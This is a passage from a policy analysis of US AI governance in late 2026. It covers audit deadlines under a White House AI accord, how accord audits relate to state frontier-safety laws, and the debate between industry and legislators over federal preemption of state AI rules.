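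The White House set deadlines on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor hired on the deadline could start work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess.

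An accord audit would not automatically count under any state law. The Illinois audit measures a developer against the state's rules, while an accord audit tests whether a company's controls work as intended. The same firm could conduct both audits if it met the Illinois requirements for auditors. The special rules in Connecticut's pilot and Ohio's bill would apply only to IVOs those states had approved.

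In California, an accord auditor would fall under AB 1405 only if it also checked compliance with state law. SB 813's relevance clause could cover the auditor's work once the state has identified suitable standards.

Signing the accord would not have satisfied Illinois's failed SB 3444 either, because the accord gives no federal agency access to the companies' models.

The audit could still be evidence under the ordinary rules, but the developers' promise to be audited may matter more, and it helps plaintiffs. Once the leading developers have all committed to outside audits, any of them will find it harder to argue that a careful company doesn't need one. The patient's lawyers would also want the jury to see that the accord calls these audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry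 Leaders* (2026).

### Industry's case for one national rule

Technology companies have lobbied for years against having to follow different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December 1 conference that preemption matters mainly as a way to get a consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do it. He argued that small businesses might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

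Conflicting duties are a real problem, but Schruers's example comes from outside frontier AI safety. On frontier AI safety, California, New York and Illinois use much the same thresholds and require similar documents. The argument about small businesses hardly applies to laws that put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it deserves little weight in a debate about audits for a few frontier developers.

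The industry has spent heavily on politics, with mixed results. Meta put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom thezvi quotes. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That total covers all of the company's lobbying of Congress, so it doesn't show how much went toward preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. CCIA later asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, which included the state's IVO pilot, but he signed it.

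### The case for keeping state laws

Opposition to preemption comes from both parties. According to McGuireWoods, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing it in November 2025. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the December conference that states had acted because Congress hadn't, and that they could test different approaches for Congress to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division would give the federal government most of what the state frontier safety laws cover. He also objected to a three-year preemption clause in the "Frontier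 AI Act", calling three years "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit on preemption, so he may have been describing another draft.

Safety groups worry mainly about how much state law a federal deal would preempt. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, another 2026 proposal, the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. Alan Butler of EPIC told the conference that Congress should match the strongest state protections. He thought ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law.

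The November 2026 elections strengthened that side. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. They also think states may move faster than Congress. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Some Democrats want federal law to expand liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.
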